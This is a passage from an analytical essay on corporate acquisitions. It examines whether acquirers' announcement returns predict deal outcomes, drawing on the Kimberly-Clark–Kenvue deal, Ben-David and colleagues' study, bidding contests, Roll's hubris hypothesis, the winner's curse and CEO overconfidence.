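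Moeller and colleagues accept that when a fall in the share price only corrects an earlier overvaluation, long-term shareholders lose nothing they would have kept. No one knows how much of the $240bn loss was this kind of correction.

### Very large gains

Fich, Nguyen and Officer (2012), in *Large Wealth Creation in Mergers and Acquisitions*, examined 8,166 US deals completed between 1995 and 2010 and found 451 that gained the acquirer's shareholders at least $500m in 2010 dollars and 545 that lost them at least that much. More than half of each group came from 1998–2001, so those years had unusually many very good market reactions as well as very bad ones.

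The two groups of acquirers were about equally large, with median market values of $24.5bn and $23bn. The large-gain acquirers had the higher Tobin's q, so high valuation was not what set the large-loss acquirers apart. The groups differed mainly in what they bought. The median price was $444m in large-gain deals and just over $1bn in large-loss deals. Large-gain deals were also less likely to be paid for mostly in shares, and their targets were more likely to come from an industry that supplied the acquirer's own. Premiums were similar, which suggests that the large-gain acquirers benefited from greater synergies rather than harder bargaining.

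But the gains look suspicious for the same reason as the losses. At least half of the large-gain deals raised the acquirer's value by more than the price of the target. Some of this is probably noise. If a share's three-day return has a standard deviation of 2.6%, a company worth $24.5bn routinely gains or loses about $640m in three days, which is above the $500m threshold. The network-equipment maker Cisco gained a total of $335bn on 36 large-gain deals and lost $341bn on 25 large-loss deals, so its extreme results almost cancelled out.

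Fich and colleagues also found that the other acquisitions by large-gain firms had average returns of zero or less, and they found the same for individual chief executives. They infer that success depends on the particular deal rather than on the firm or its managers. Random variation would produce the same pattern. Either way, a single enormous gain or loss is a poor guide to how good a company's managers are at making acquisitions.

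### Kimberly-Clark's bid for Kenvue

On 3 November 2025 Kimberly-Clark, which makes Huggies nappies and Kleenex tissues, agreed to buy Kenvue, the maker of the painkiller Tylenol. Bloomberg Law's *Kimberly-Clark Tanks on Deal to Buy Tylenol Maker Kenvue* (2025) put the offer at $21.01 a share, a 46% premium, for a total of roughly $40bn. Kimberly-Clark's shares fell 15% to $102.27, their worst day since the crash of October 1987, according to KFF Health News' *With Tylenol Deal, Kimberly-Clark Has Worst Day Since Stock Crash Of 1987*.

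Investors had several reasons for concern about the deal. An analyst cited in Chapman (2025), *Tylenol to join Kleenex, Huggies and Listerine in $48.7 billion takeover deal*, worried about its size, Kenvue's weak record and the poor results of earlier mergers in the industry. President Trump had also been promoting an unproven link between Tylenol and autism.

Kenvue's owners were to receive $3.50 in cash and 0.14625 Kimberly-Clark shares for each of their own, and 46% of the combined company. These terms imply that Kimberly-Clark was worth about $39.5bn before the announcement and lost about $5.8bn, or 14 cents per dollar spent. Kenvue's shares rose by 12%, a gain of about $3.3bn, so the two companies together lost about $2.5bn. (These figures are not adjusted for the market's movement that day.)

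This loss is small enough for overpayment to explain, unlike many of the losses of 1998–2001. If the deal was certain to close and produced no synergy, Kimberly-Clark's owners would have owned 54% of a company worth about $60bn after the cash payment. That is 17% less than they had before, slightly worse than the actual fall. So if investors were sure the deal would close, the fall implies that they expected total synergies of only about $2bn, although the companies promised $2.1bn a year. But Kenvue's shares traded well below the value of the offer, which suggests investors doubted the deal would close. In that case, the fall implies that they thought even less of either the combination or Kimberly-Clark itself.

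The shareholders still approved the deal. Kimberly-Clark and Kenvue (2026) reported that holders of about 96% of the Kimberly-Clark shares present at the January meeting voted to issue the new stock. It is therefore hard to say that managers forced the purchase on unwilling owners, though some who disliked it may have sold beforehand.

The acquisition closed on 2 November 2026. Three days later Kimberly-Clark's shares stood at $111.70, as Jain (2026) reported in *Huggies Maker Kimberly-Clark Says China Diaper Allegations Were Unfounded*. This was 9% above the close on the day the deal was announced but 7% below the price before the announcement. A year of other news, including a slump in nappy sales in China, came between the announcement and this price, so the price is weak evidence of whether investors' first reaction was right.

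Most of the savings have yet to arrive. secwatch.observer's *Kimberly-Clark closes Kenvue acquisition* (2026) lists about $3.1bn of integration charges through 2029 and special share options for three executives, including $6.6m worth for the chief executive. The options have an exercise price of at least $120, so they will pay off only if the shares climb back above their pre-deal price.

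## Does the first market reaction tell good acquisitions from bad ones?

When Kimberly-Clark's shares fell 15%, investors may have disliked the purchase of Kenvue, or they may have learned something discouraging about Kimberly-Clark itself. A short formula separates these causes. Let NPV be what a deal would be worth to the acquirer's owners if it closed, p the probability that investors gave the deal before the announcement, and c the probability they give it afterwards. The share price contained p × NPV before the news and contains c × NPV after it. X stands for everything else that changes the acquirer's value over those days, chiefly news about its stand-alone business:

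change in the acquirer's value = (c − p) × NPV + X

Suppose a good deal has an NPV of +$1bn for the acquirer. The announcement raises investors' estimate of the chance that the deal will close from 30% to 90%, but it also reveals that the acquirer's own business is worth $2bn less than they had believed. The acquirer's market value changes by (0.9 − 0.3) × $1bn − $2bn = −$1.4bn.

Anyone who treated the fall in the acquirer's market value as the deal's NPV would be wrong by $2.4bn. If the managers cancelled the deal in response, shareholders would lose another $0.9bn, because they would give up the deal's gains and the bad news about the business would still be true. The announcement return can also be positive when the deal is bad, for instance when a new chief executive's first acquisition convinces investors that the firm finally has a strategy.

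### How the acquisitions turned out

Ben-David and colleagues compared announcement returns with four later outcomes. The Journal of Finance published their study in 2026, with Ruidi Huang as a fourth author. Ben-David summarizes the published version in *The (Missing) Relation Between Acquisition Announcement Returns and Value Creation*, and its main figures match those in the January 2025 working paper.

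One of the outcomes is goodwill impairment. Goodwill is the part of the purchase price above the fair value of the target's identifiable net assets, and an acquirer must write it down when the acquired business loses value. An accounting reform in 2001 made companies report these write-downs in more detail, so the researchers could trace them to particular deals through the notes to the accounts. They counted a deal as a failure if the acquirer wrote down a material part of its goodwill within five years. About 15% of the deals failed by this test, and the average write-down was 57% of the purchase price.

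The next two outcomes use return on assets, a firm's profit divided by its assets. The researchers subtracted the industry average from each acquirer's return on assets, then used the firm's record before the deal to estimate how well it should have done afterward. The difference between its actual and expected performance is its abnormal return on assets. The last outcome is whether the deal closed.

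| Outcome | Deals | Average | Correlation with three-day announcement return |
|---|---|---|---|
| No goodwill write-down within five years | 6,128 | 85.2% | −0.004 |
| Abnormal return on assets, years 1–3 | 28,710 | −0.2 points | 0.003 |
| Abnormal return on assets, years 4–6 | 22,577 | −0.2 points | −0.010 |
| Deal completed | 39,585 | 94.4% | 0.015 |

Even the largest of these correlations means that announcement returns account for only about 0.02% of the variation in the outcome.

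The correlation between announcement returns and avoiding a later write-down is near zero, and the sample is large enough to rule out a strong relation. An announcement return 10 percentage points higher was associated with a 0.2-point lower chance of avoiding a write-down (95% confidence interval about −2.3 to +1.9 points). Even a 1.9-point increase would be a modest effect, because 10 points is a very large difference in announcement returns.

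Eleven-day returns and the combined return of acquirer and target did no better. Returns measured from the announcement until the deal closed were weakly related to write-downs, but that window includes more than ten weeks of other news on average.

The working paper finds a small but statistically significant link between announcement returns and deal completion. After controls for features of the deal and the acquirer, a return 10 percentage points lower raised the chance of withdrawal by 0.5 percentage points. Ben-David's statement that announcement returns correlate with none of the four outcomes is therefore slightly too strong.

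The researchers also looked for a type of deal in which the announcement return does tell good acquisitions from bad ones. They split the sample 29 ways, for example into serial acquirers, public targets and cash deals, and ran 116 regressions. The relation was significant and had the right sign in 19 of them. Chance alone would produce about three, so the return may be weakly informative for some types of deal, but no type showed the relation for more than two of the four outcomes. They then combined characteristics in every possible way and ran 22,298 regressions on write-downs. Only 59 gave a significant result with the right sign both before and after 2010.

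### Forecasts from public information

Announcement returns could be defended on the grounds that nobody could have predicted these outcomes. To test this, Ben-David and colleagues built a simple forecasting model from facts known on the announcement day, including the acquirer's size, debt, cash flow and recent share performance, the relative size of the deal, the means of payment and whether the target was public. They fitted the model to the earlier deals and used it to predict the later ones.

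The model's forecasts were significantly related to all four outcomes. They explained about 15% of the variation in completion but only 3–4% of the variation in write-downs and return on assets. Announcement returns did worse, explaining essentially none of the variation in any outcome. The model even predicted a slightly higher chance of a write-down for the deals with the highest announcement returns.

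The researchers also compared acquirers' share prices over five years with those of firms of similar size, valuation and recent performance. The 30% of acquirers with the best forecasts beat the 30% with the worst by 8 to 11 percentage points, depending on which outcome the model predicted. Sorting the acquirers by announcement return instead gave differences between −0.8 and 2.8 points, none significant at the 5% level. Investors could not have earned the larger spread by the same method, because the researchers fitted each year's model to outcomes that became known only later. But the larger spread does suggest that the first reaction left out information that was already public.

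If announcement returns identified bad deals, managers could serve their owners by abandoning the deals that investors disliked and completing the others. The table shows acquirers' average five-year returns, adjusted in the same way, for deals announced after 2001:

| Investors' first reaction | Deal completed | Deal withdrawn |
|---|---|---|
| Worst three-tenths | −15% | −35% |
| Best three-tenths | −1% | −16% |

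When investors reacted badly to a deal, firms that withdrew did 20 points worse than firms that completed the deal. When investors reacted well, firms that completed the deal did 15 points better than firms that withdrew. Following investors' reaction in both cases therefore produced a net loss of 5 points, whereas following the forecasting model produced a net gain of 21 points.

Firms that withdrew their bids did worse whether investors had first reacted well or badly, perhaps because firms in trouble are more likely to abandon bids. The figures therefore do not show that withdrawing from a deal investors disliked harms a company. They are evidence against the idea that managers could have helped shareholders simply by letting the share price reaction decide whether to go ahead.

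### Sixteen types of deal

The noise in single announcement returns largely averages out over big groups of deals. Ben-David and colleagues sorted their sample into 16 such groups by payment method, target type, acquirer size and relative deal size. The group with the highest average announcement return, +2.8%, consisted of deals in which small acquirers bought relatively large private companies and did not pay entirely in cash. It also had the highest write-down rate, 25%. The group with the lowest average return, −2.6%, had middling outcomes.

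According to Ben-David's summary, the best-received group had the worst outcomes of all 16. It did rank last on write-downs, but it came 14th when the researchers averaged its ranks on the four outcomes. Across all 16 groups, the rank correlation between announcement returns and outcomes is about −0.2. With so few groups, this is indistinguishable from zero, so it doesn't support the usual view that higher announcement returns indicate better acquisitions.

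Studies of announcement returns have led many people to believe that cash deals are better than share deals, that private targets are better than public ones, and that small acquirers make better acquisitions than large ones. Only the belief about private targets agrees with these later outcomes.

Golubov and colleagues had already found that share deals look bad mainly because issuing shares is itself bad news, which explains part of the conflict over payment. In the formula, X is negative on average in share deals, and averaging over more deals doesn't remove this effect.

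### Are write-downs and profits better measures?

The case against announcement returns depends on the quality of the outcome measures that Ben-David and colleagues compare them with. Write-downs do seem to reflect real losses. Acquirers that made them were more likely to perform badly and to delist in distress, and their shares fell an average of 2.8% when they reported earnings that included the write-down.

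But managers have some choice over when to write down goodwill and by how much. A large company can also hide a failing acquisition inside a profitable division, because accountants test goodwill for the division as a whole. This could bias the comparison of the 16 groups by making large acquirers and relatively small deals look better than they are. Ben-David and colleagues tried to limit the problem by studying only deals worth at least 5% of the acquirer's market value and only large write-downs. Announcement returns still did not predict write-downs among the relatively large deals.

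A write-down can also follow a deal that was good for the acquirer's owners. An acquirer that pays with overpriced shares records the target at an inflated price, so it will probably have to write down the goodwill later. Its long-term owners may still be better off than they would have been without the deal, as AOL's purchase of Time Warner showed.

Return on assets has a different weakness, which is that it can rise even when a company overpays for a target. In a hypothetical example, a company earns $500m a year on assets of $10bn, a return of 5%. It pays $1bn for a target that earns $80m a year, forever. If investors require a return of 10% on such a business, the target is worth $80m ÷ 0.10 = $800m, and the deal has an NPV of −$200m. But the company now earns $580m on $11bn of assets, which raises its return on assets to 5.3%.

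Ben-David and colleagues defend their measures mainly by showing that they are correlated with one another. Deals without a write-down tend to have higher abnormal returns on assets (a correlation of 0.13), and each of these outcomes has a correlation of 0.22 to 0.26 with five-year share returns. However, a company in decline is likely to have low profits, a falling share price and write-downs whether or not its acquisition was a mistake. Some of the correlation may therefore reflect the acquirer's overall performance rather than the deal, which is the same problem Ben-David and colleagues find in announcement returns.

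All of these measures also reflect what happened after the deal, including bad luck such as a recession that ruins a sensible purchase, while NPV depends on what investors could reasonably expect. Bad luck would weaken the relation between announcement returns and outcomes even if every announcement return measured NPV perfectly, but it would not explain why a few public facts forecast the outcomes better than the returns do.

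Two older studies found that investors' first reaction was informative. According to Ben-David and colleagues, Healy, Palepu and Ruback (1992) linked announcement returns to later improvements in cash flow in 42 large acquisitions. Kaplan and Weisbach (1992) found that announcement returns had been lower for the 37 acquisitions later sold at a loss than for the 71 sold at a gain. Both samples are small, and the second covers only businesses that the acquirers chose to sell.

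Even so, the older findings, which come from data on the 1970s and early 1980s, may have been right for their time. In Ben-David and colleagues' own sample, announcement returns are significantly related to return on assets over the next three years for deals announced between 1980 and 1990, but not for deals in any later period.

### Reactions larger than the deal

In 2020 Microsoft bought CyberX, a security company, for about $160m. Microsoft's announcement return was 2.25%, or $33.5bn, which is about 200 times the price. Two years later it bought the games company Activision Blizzard for $68bn, and its announcement return was almost the same, at 2.42%, or $55.3bn. The purchase of CyberX cannot plausibly have been worth $33.5bn to Microsoft.

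Ben-David and colleagues call a dollar return implausible if it is larger than the price of the target. A gain that large would mean the target's owners sold for less than half of what the company was worth to the buyer. By this test, 91% of 140 acquisitions by Cisco have implausible returns. In the full sample, the share is about 27% for both gains and losses.

The size of the dollar return depends mostly on the size of the acquirer. To measure this, the researchers estimated

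log |dollar return| = α + β × log(price of the target) + γ × log(acquirer's market value) + e

Measured on the same scale, the acquirer's market value mattered at least six times as much as the price of the target, and up to 13 times as much in other versions of the test. For deals below the median relative size, the price of the target made no difference. Its influence grew with relative size, but even in a merger of equals it reached only about half the total.

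Ben-David and colleagues infer that the announcement mainly gives investors information about the acquirer, but ordinary price movements would produce the same pattern. Microsoft was worth about $1.5 trillion when it bought CyberX. If its three-day return has a standard deviation of 2.6%, its value routinely rises or falls by nearly $40bn over three days, which is more than the whole reaction to CyberX. The regression shows that something proportional to the acquirer's size dominates the reaction, but it can't distinguish new information about the acquirer from ordinary price movements.

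If X were only noise, it would average out over many deals, and the average announcement return of a large group would still be a good guide to their average NPV, after allowing for probabilities. News that usually points the same way would not average out. The results for the 16 types of deal suggest that X is more than noise, provided that the later outcomes are good measures.

Withdrawn bids offer a test, because any part of the announcement return caused by the deal should reverse when the bid is withdrawn. Moeller and colleagues had only six such bids to examine, but Ben-David and colleagues had 2,141. In the larger sample, the acquirer's shares rose on withdrawal in 53% of cases where the announcement return had been negative, and fell in 55% of cases where it had been positive. Both figures are close to 50%, as they would be if the announcement return had little to do with the deal.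 But the test is inconclusive, because noise would also pull the figures towards 50%, as would investors who had already guessed that a bid would fail.

### Deals that investors saw coming

If investors expect a deal, part of its NPV is already in the acquirer's share price. If they put the probability of a deal with an NPV of $1bn at 80% before the announcement and 90% after it, the announcement adds only $100m to the acquirer's value. A bad deal that investors expected would also cause only a small fall. Serial acquirers are an obvious case, because investors may have priced in years of future purchases.

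Anticipation can reverse the sign of the reaction. Suppose rumours have made investors 80% sure that a company will complete a good acquisition worth $1bn to its shareholders. They then learn from the announcement that the target's board objects, and they lower the probability to 60%. The acquirer's market value changes by (0.6 − 0.8) × $1bn = −$200m, even though the deal is good and X is zero.

Investors seem to anticipate most acquisitions. Cai, Song and Walkling (2011) treated a bid as a surprise if it followed a long lull in acquisitions in the same industry. Ben-David and colleagues report that, by this test, 82% of deals were anticipated. Acquirers' shares also tend to rise in the weeks before an announcement, by an average of 7% in one study they cite.

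Ben-David and colleagues tried several ways to remove anticipated deals from their sample. They dropped 1,047 deals that press reports or a database had flagged as rumours, then 3,681 deals where rumours had named either company, and then all 28,266 deals by firms that had made another acquisition in the previous five years. They also applied versions of Cai, Song and Walkling's test. Announcement returns did not reliably predict outcomes in any of the remaining samples, or when the researchers started the event window 41 trading days before the announcement.

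The strictest of these tests has little statistical power because it drops every deal that came within a year of another in the same industry. That leaves 5–8% of the sample, or only a few hundred deals with data on write-downs. The other tests keep enough deals to make it unlikely that anticipation fully explains the missing relation between announcement returns and deal outcomes.

Anticipation also cannot explain reactions like Microsoft's. It makes the reaction smaller than the deal's NPV, so allowing for it would raise the implied value of CyberX above $33.5bn.

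Doubt about whether a deal will close has a similar damping effect, because it lowers c. Ben-David and colleagues therefore repeated their tests on deals that their model rated very likely to close. Only one of 21 regressions gave a significant result.

### Winners and losers of the same contest

Savor and Lu used failed bids to estimate how acquirers would have done without their deals. *Winning by Losing* (Malmendier, Moretti and Peters, 2012) instead studied contests in which two or more listed companies bid for the same target. The loser wanted the same business at the same time, so its later performance suggests how the winner would have done without the deal.

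This method works best when either bidder could have won. If one bidder values the target far more highly than its rival, the rival soon drops out, so the researchers used the longer half of the contests. These lasted about 13 months on average, compared with about four for the rest. Press reports confirmed that bidders in the long contests often raised their offers several times.

The study's 2016 revision covers US contests from 1985 to 2012, with 112 winners and 121 losers. For each bidder, Malmendier and colleagues added up its share returns from the month before the first bid to three years after the winner completed the deal, and subtracted the market's return. They then compared winner and loser within each contest. If the winner gained 40% and the loser 64%, for example, the winner did 24 points worse, whatever the market's return, because the same amount is subtracted from both.

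Winners' and losers' share prices had moved closely together in the three years before the contests. Afterwards, winners did 24 percentage points worse than losers. The gap was 35 points in contests that newspapers had also reported, and 14 points in a sample from other countries, where the data are less reliable.

Announcement returns did not predict how winners later performed against their rivals. Winners' average announcement return was slightly negative but not significantly different from zero. Across contests, winners with better announcement returns if anything tended to do worse against their rivals later, but this relation was not significant either.

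The size of the gap is uncertain. In an April 2012 paper, Malmendier and colleagues used a sample of 172 bidders, relied mainly on the quarter of contests that lasted longest, and estimated the gap at about 50 points. Contests are also unusual deals, with an average premium of 63%, compared with 48% in a large sample of uncontested bids.

Overpayment seems unlikely to explain the whole gap. The average premium in the contests equaled 10% of the winner's market value, so a typical winner that gained no synergy would have lost about 10%, less than half of the gap. Malmendier and colleagues also found that the premium's size did not predict which winners did badly. They point instead to debt, which rose much more at winners than at losers after the deal.

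The gap could also exist because the losers gained. Their shares jumped at the end of the contest and kept rising relative to the market, while winners roughly matched the market or fell behind. A merger can help rivals, for instance if the merged company cuts output and industry prices rise. Malmendier and colleagues reply that companies would not fight for months to win a deal that benefits whoever loses it. This holds only if bidders act in their owners' interest, since managers who were overconfident or wanted a larger firm might fight just as hard.

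These results seem to conflict with the advantage that Savor and Lu found in completing share bids. But Savor and Lu found no such advantage for cash bids, and cash deals also did worse in Malmendier and colleagues' contests. The gap there was 56 points for cash deals and 20 points for share deals, although the difference was not significant. Announcement returns suggest instead that cash deals are better.

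### Why long windows need a good comparison

A longer window gives investors more time to learn how a deal has worked out, but it also leaves more room for error in estimating normal returns. Goldsmith-Pinkham and Lyu examined short and long windows in 14,847 US mergers. They compared the usual adjustment for the market's return with a synthetic control, a basket of other shares that had tracked the acquirer's returns before the deal. The average announcement return over three days was 0.8% by one method and 0.7% by the other.

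Over a year, different methods gave very different results, partly because acquirers tend to buy after their shares have done well. In the year before the announcement, their shares gained 0.14% a day on average, while the market gained 0.05%. In two standard models, the constant a in the formula for normal returns was therefore about 0.08 points a day, which assumes that the outperformance would continue. This adds only 0.24 points to the expected return over three days, but 20 points over a trading year of 250 days.

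Acquirers' returns were back in line with the market's within about 30 days of the announcement. If researchers set the benchmark 20 percentage points above the market's return for the year, an acquirer that matched the market would show an abnormal return of −20%, even if the acquisition had done no harm. This kind of error may explain some of the poor long-run performance that researchers have blamed on acquisitions.

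Goldsmith-Pinkham and Lyu therefore prefer comparisons such as the bidding contests. When they re-examined these, winners still did worse than losers after the announcement, but the decline was small, and most standard models produced much larger ones. Their results are also a reason for caution about the 8 to 11 points by which Ben-David and colleagues' model separated good acquirers from bad ones, since that spread depends on five years of adjusted share returns. The findings on write-downs and return on assets don't depend on such returns.

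The agreement between methods over three days shows that event studies measure the change in the acquirer's value accurately on average. That change may not equal the value of the deal, because every method leaves X in the result. A study that finds low announcement returns among overconfident or self-serving managers has therefore shown only that investors marked down their companies. Showing that those managers also made bad acquisitions requires further evidence, such as write-downs, resales at a loss or a comparison with a losing bidder for the same target.

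## Do acquirers overpay because they overrate their own judgement?

A manager can overpay without wanting a larger firm. In *The Hubris Hypothesis of Corporate Takeovers*, Roll (1986) argued that honest valuation errors could explain both the premiums acquirers pay and the poor returns that follow.

### How honest errors produce a premium

In its extreme form, the argument has four premises:

- The market price of a listed target is an accurate measure of what the company is worth.
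- The acquirer can add nothing to that value, so there is no synergy.
- The acquirer's managers make their own estimate, which is right on average but may be too high or too low in any one case.
- They bid if their estimate is above the market price. If it is below, they drop the idea, because the target's owners would refuse such an offer.

Outsiders therefore never learn of the low estimates, and every bid they see comes from an estimate that was too high.

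Suppose a target is worth $100 and managers' errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of $15. Half of the estimates fall below $100 and never become bids. The upper half of a normal distribution has a mean √(2/π), or about 0.80, standard deviations above the centre. If managers bid what they think the target is worth, the average bid is

$100 + 0.80 × $15 ≈ $112

The 12% premium consists entirely of error, even though managers' estimates were right on average. Premiums of 30% would require the standard deviation of their estimates to be about $38, which is a lot for a listed company with published accounts.

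The fourth premise is not quite true. Weitzel and Kling show in *Sold Below Value?* that offers below the market price are frequent and are not measurement errors. But if low estimates lead to bids less often than high ones do, the bids outsiders see will still be too high on average.

Managers show hubris by disregarding the market price as evidence of a target's value. A rational manager would combine that price with their own estimate. If the market's error has a standard deviation of $5, the manager's has one of $15, and the two errors are independent, the best combined estimate gives the market price a weight of 15² ÷ (15² + 5²) = 90%. A manager who values a target trading at $100 at $130 should then lower the estimate to $103. Bidding $130 would give the market price no weight.

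### The winner's curse

Roll's argument applies the winner's curse. When several bidders compete for something of uncertain value, the one who overestimates it most tends to win. Capen, Clapp and Campbell, engineers at Atlantic Richfield, described the problem in 1971, after oil companies earned disappointing returns on drilling rights in the Gulf of Mexico. Thaler (1988), in *The Winner's Curse*, distinguishes a severe form, in which the winner loses money, from a milder one, in which the winner only earns less than expected.

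The winner's curse gets worse as the number of bidders grows. In the example above, the highest of ten independent estimates averages $123, and the highest of fifty averages $134. A bidder with many rivals has to bid more aggressively to win, but winning is also stronger evidence that its estimate was too high.

When there are more bidders, people seem to notice only the need to bid more. Thaler describes experiments in which Kagel and Levin auctioned objects of uncertain value. Groups of three to five bidders made about 65% of the profit that optimal bidding would have earned. Bidders in groups of six or seven should have been more cautious, but they raised their bids. They lost an average of $0.88 per auction, while optimal bidding would have earned them $4.68.

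Samuelson and Bazerman designed a similar problem about a takeover. The target is worth between $0 and $100 a share under its present managers, with every value equally likely, and would be worth 50% more under the acquirer's. The target's managers know the true value and accept any bid at or above it. Most participants reasoned that the target was worth $50 on average, and therefore $75 to them, so they bid between $50 and $75.

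This reasoning is wrong because the target accepts only when its value is low. A bid of $60 succeeds if the target is worth $60 or less. Such a target is worth $30 on average, or $45 to the acquirer, so the acquirer loses an average of $15. Any successful bid B loses money on average, because the company is worth an average of only 0.75 × B to the acquirer. The best choice is not to bid, but more than 90% of participants made a bid.

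Experience helped very little. When 69 business students played the game 20 times, with money at stake and feedback after each round, only five learned to bid a dollar or less. In a separate series of auctions, experienced construction managers did no better than students, although such mistakes at work would bankrupt their firms. The experimenters' explanation was that the managers relied on rules of thumb that worked only in their own trade. Laboratory results may therefore exaggerate the errors of managers who often buy similar companies. The winner's curse also doesn't depend on vanity, since an AI system that bid its own unbiased estimates would overpay too.

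Managers may trust their own judgement because their companies have recently done well. Thaler cites Asquith's finding that successful bidders had beaten the market by 14.3% over a 460-day period ending shortly before the merger. Some of that was probably luck, and managers who mistake luck for skill will expect to do well with any company they buy.

### What pure hubris predicts

If all of Roll's premises hold, a takeover only moves money from the acquirer's owners to the target's. In the example, the target gains $12 and the acquirer loses $12 plus fees for lawyers and bankers, so the combined return should be zero or slightly negative. Roll reviewed the evidence available in 1986 and found nothing that convincingly contradicted even this extreme version of his hypothesis.

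Later evidence contradicts the pure hubris explanation. Andrade and colleagues found positive combined returns over 25 years, and Dessaint and colleagues found that these returns had risen since the 1980s. Pure hubris also can't explain the combined losses of 1998–2001, which were far larger than any fees.

Humphery-Jenner, Masulis and Swan (2016), in *Do Wealth Creating Mergers and Acquisitions Really Hurt Bidder Shareholders?*, put the average combined gain much higher, at 15.4% of the two firms' assets, with more than three-quarters going to the acquirer. They argue that bids reveal bad news about the acquirer's own prospects, which hides the gain. To correct for this, they used bids that failed for outside reasons as a benchmark, as Savor and Lu had done. An earlier method, which allowed for the chance of failure but not for the bad news, had put the gain at 7.3%. The estimate therefore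 depends heavily on the correction for bad news, but both figures are well above zero.

Hubris also implies that an acquirer's shares should rise when its bid fails, but the evidence is mixed. Humphery-Jenner and colleagues found that shares fell. Savor and Lu found that the shares of companies bidding with their own stock rose on average, and Ben-David and colleagues found that rises and falls were almost equally common.

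Acquirers gain when they buy private companies and lose when they buy public ones. If the trap in Samuelson and Bazerman's game were the main cause of overpayment, they should do worst on private companies, because the owners know far more than any buyer does and there is no market price to correct a buyer's mistake.

None of this rules out hubris as part of the explanation, since an acquirer can overpay even when the combined return is positive.

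### Three motives and one correlation

Berkovitch and Narayanan (1993), in *Motives for Takeovers*, proposed a way to separate hubris from synergy and self-interest. They looked at how the target's gain varies with the total gain of both companies. In this invented example, the targets gain the same amounts whatever the acquirers' motive:

| Acquirers' motive | Total gain in three deals | Target's gain in each | Correlation |
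|---|---|---|---|
| Synergy | $10m, $20m, $30m | $5m, $10m, $15m | Positive |
| Hubris | $1m, −$2m, $1m | $5m, $10m, $15m | Zero |
| Self-interest | −$10m, −$20m, −$30m | $5m, $10m, $15m | Negative |

When synergy is the motive, the target's owners bargain for a share of it, so they gain more when the synergy is larger. Under hubris, the target's gain comes from the acquirer's mistake, which is unrelated to the value the deal creates. A self-interested manager who badly wants a target will accept more harm to the acquirer, and the target's owners can use that eagerness to charge more.

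Berkovitch and Narayanan concluded that synergy was the main motive in takeovers with a positive total gain, although hubris seemed to be present too. They concluded that self-interest was the main motive in takeovers with a negative total gain.

The test is less reliable with real share prices. Random movement in the target's price affects both the target's gain and the total gain, which pushes the correlation between them up. News about the acquirer's stand-alone value affects only the total gain, which pushes the correlation towards zero and can make synergy look like hubris.

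A negative correlation can also arise without self-interest. In Roll's model, managers misjudge only the target's value. But managers who overrate their own ability to run the target may also damage it, and the more they overrate themselves, the more they may pay and the more harm they may do.

### Chief executives who bet on themselves

A more direct approach is to identify overconfident managers by their behaviour outside acquisitions. Malmendier and Tate (2004), in *Who Makes Acquisitions?*, did this using the stock options of chief executives at 477 large US companies between 1980 and 1994. Missing accounts reduced the main sample to about 320 companies.

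An option lets its holder buy the company's shares at a fixed exercise price, so its value rises with the share price. The typical option in the sample lasted ten years, and its holder could exercise all of it after four. Chief executives can't sell these options or easily hedge them, and their jobs already depend on the same company. A cautious chief executive should therefore exercise an option well before it expires, if the share price has risen enough, and invest the money elsewhere. By one benchmark, an option with an exercise price of $10 should be exercised in its ninth year if the share price reaches $14.

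Malmendier and Tate classed chief executives as overconfident if they had ever held an option until its final year, which 13% had done. At the start of that year, the median share price was 278% above the exercise price, or $37.80 for an exercise price of $10. These executives kept a large part of their wealth in their company when they could have taken a big profit.

The measure helps to separate hubris from deliberate empire-building. Both should lead to more acquisitions, especially at companies with plenty of cash, so a link between cash and acquisitions is consistent with either. But managers who know they are wasting shareholders' money have little reason to bet their own money on the share price.

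Malmendier and Tate allowed for the possibility that overconfidence can also discourage acquisitions. Overconfident managers also think that investors undervalue their company, so they are reluctant to pay in shares. If the market values a company at $10bn and its chief executive thinks it is worth $13bn, paying $1bn in shares feels like paying about $1.3bn. An overconfident manager who is short of cash may therefore turn down even a good acquisition.

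On average, however, overconfident chief executives did buy more. Their odds of completing an acquisition in a given year were 1.68 times those of other chief executives, which works out to a probability of about 14% instead of 9%. The count excludes targets worth less than 5% of the acquirer. The effect came mainly from purchases outside the company's own industry and was strongest at companies that did not need to issue shares.

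Comparing chief executives of the same company raised the ratio to 2.53. At Colgate-Palmolive, for example, Keith Crane never held an option until its final year and made no acquisitions in his four years in the sample. His successor, Reuben Mark, held options that long and made four acquisitions in 11 years.

Investors also reacted worse to bids by overconfident chief executives. The version published in 2008 gives average announcement returns of −0.90% for their bids and −0.12% for other chief executives' bids. In the 2004 paper, the difference remained after controls for the means of payment, the acquirer's governance, the chief executive's shareholding and whether the two companies were in related businesses.

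This gap is evidence of worse deals only if announcements reveal equally bad news about the acquirer in both groups, as Malmendier and Tate assume. That assumption may be wrong if, for instance, the shares of overconfident managers' companies are more overvalued.

### Is it really overconfidence?

Malmendier and Tate doubt that the chief executives held their options because they knew good news was coming, since inside information would have to stay favourable for years to explain such long delays. They also calculated that, on average, these executives would have made more money by using their options earlier. The acquisitions were spread evenly over the executives' time in office, whereas they might have clustered in the last years of the options' lives if executives had been waiting for the deals to pay off.

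A taste for risk could also explain late exercise and frequent acquisitions. But it does not obviously explain why these managers strongly preferred to pay with cash or debt unless the market seemed to overvalue their company. That pattern fits a belief that their shares were too cheap.

Malmendier and Tate built a second measure from the business press. They counted articles that called a chief executive "confident" or "optimistic" and compared them with articles that used words such as "cautious", "steady" or "frugal", checking each by hand. This measure was strongly correlated with the first and gave similar results. But journalists may call chief executives confident because they make bold acquisitions, so the press measure is weak evidence on its own.

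The option measure relies on hindsight. One late exercise classifies a chief executive as overconfident for their whole time in office, including the years before it. Those who stay longer have more chances to qualify, and an option is worth holding to the end only if the company has done well. Controls for cash flow and market valuation and comparisons within companies help, but the measure may still partly reflect long and successful careers.

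### Bidding more than a deal needs

An acquirer can overpay and still gain from a deal, and its shares can fall even when it bid sensibly. *Empirical Evidence of Overbidding in M&A Contests* (de Bodt, Cousin and Roll, 2016) therefore tested whether the last dollar of the premium was worth paying.

As before, let S be the synergy, P the premium and c the probability that the deal closes. F is what the acquirer loses if the deal fails, for instance because a rival gets ahead. The acquirer's expected profit is

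c × (S − P) − (1 − c) × F

A higher premium makes the deal more likely to close but less profitable. At the best premium these effects balance, so a small increase should leave expected profit unchanged:

(change in c per extra dollar) × (S − P + F) − c = 0

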